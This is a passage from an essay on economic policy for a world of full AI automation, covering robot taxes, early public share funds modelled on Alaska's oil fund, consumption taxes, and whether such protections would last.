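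A country that taxed robots that heavily would also lose business to countries that didn't. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the planner who kept wages rising eventually gave up almost all of the output that full automation would have produced. No country could give up that much output for long while facing a hostile rival, unless the rival agreed to do the same. Slowing automation for a few years is more plausible, and it could give governments time to set up payments before people needed them.

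### Building protections early

Full automation might weaken the power people now have through strikes and votes, which is a good reason to create protections early. Existing funds offer a precedent for this. Alaska set up its oil fund in the 1970s, while workers were still building the pipeline that would carry most of the state's oil.

Buying shares early could also be cheap insurance. Suppose the United States put 1 percent of its output, about $300 billion, into a fund every year. At returns of 5 percent, the fund would hold about $3.8 trillion after ten years. If AI stalled, the fund could pay each adult only about $700 a year, but people would still have their wages. If full automation arrived and returns rose to 50 percent, the fund would pass $5.8 trillion after one more year, enough to pay every adult $10,800 a year. A government that waited might have to pay more for the same shares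 because investors would already expect those returns.

Korinek and Lockwood also recommend that governments prepare by improving how they collect consumption taxes and learning to identify profits they can tax without discouraging investment. Most of these steps would be useful even if wages never fell. Introducing a heavy tax on all capital early would be much riskier, for the reason Albrecht gives.

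There is a case for waiting, because a richer economy could pay for everything more easily and voters who still have good jobs may see no need for a fund. Trammell and Ho also think it may be too fatalistic to assume that support for people will collapse when their labor loses its value, since every developed country already supports large groups who don't work.

Even if a government acts early, later ones can undo what it set up. Alaska followed its dividend formula for 34 years, then stopped during a budget crisis, even though Alaskans still had jobs and votes, and the economy still needed them. Some Alaskans have proposed putting the dividend into the state constitution, which would make it harder to cut. Shares in people's own names would be harder still to take back, as long as the courts protected them.
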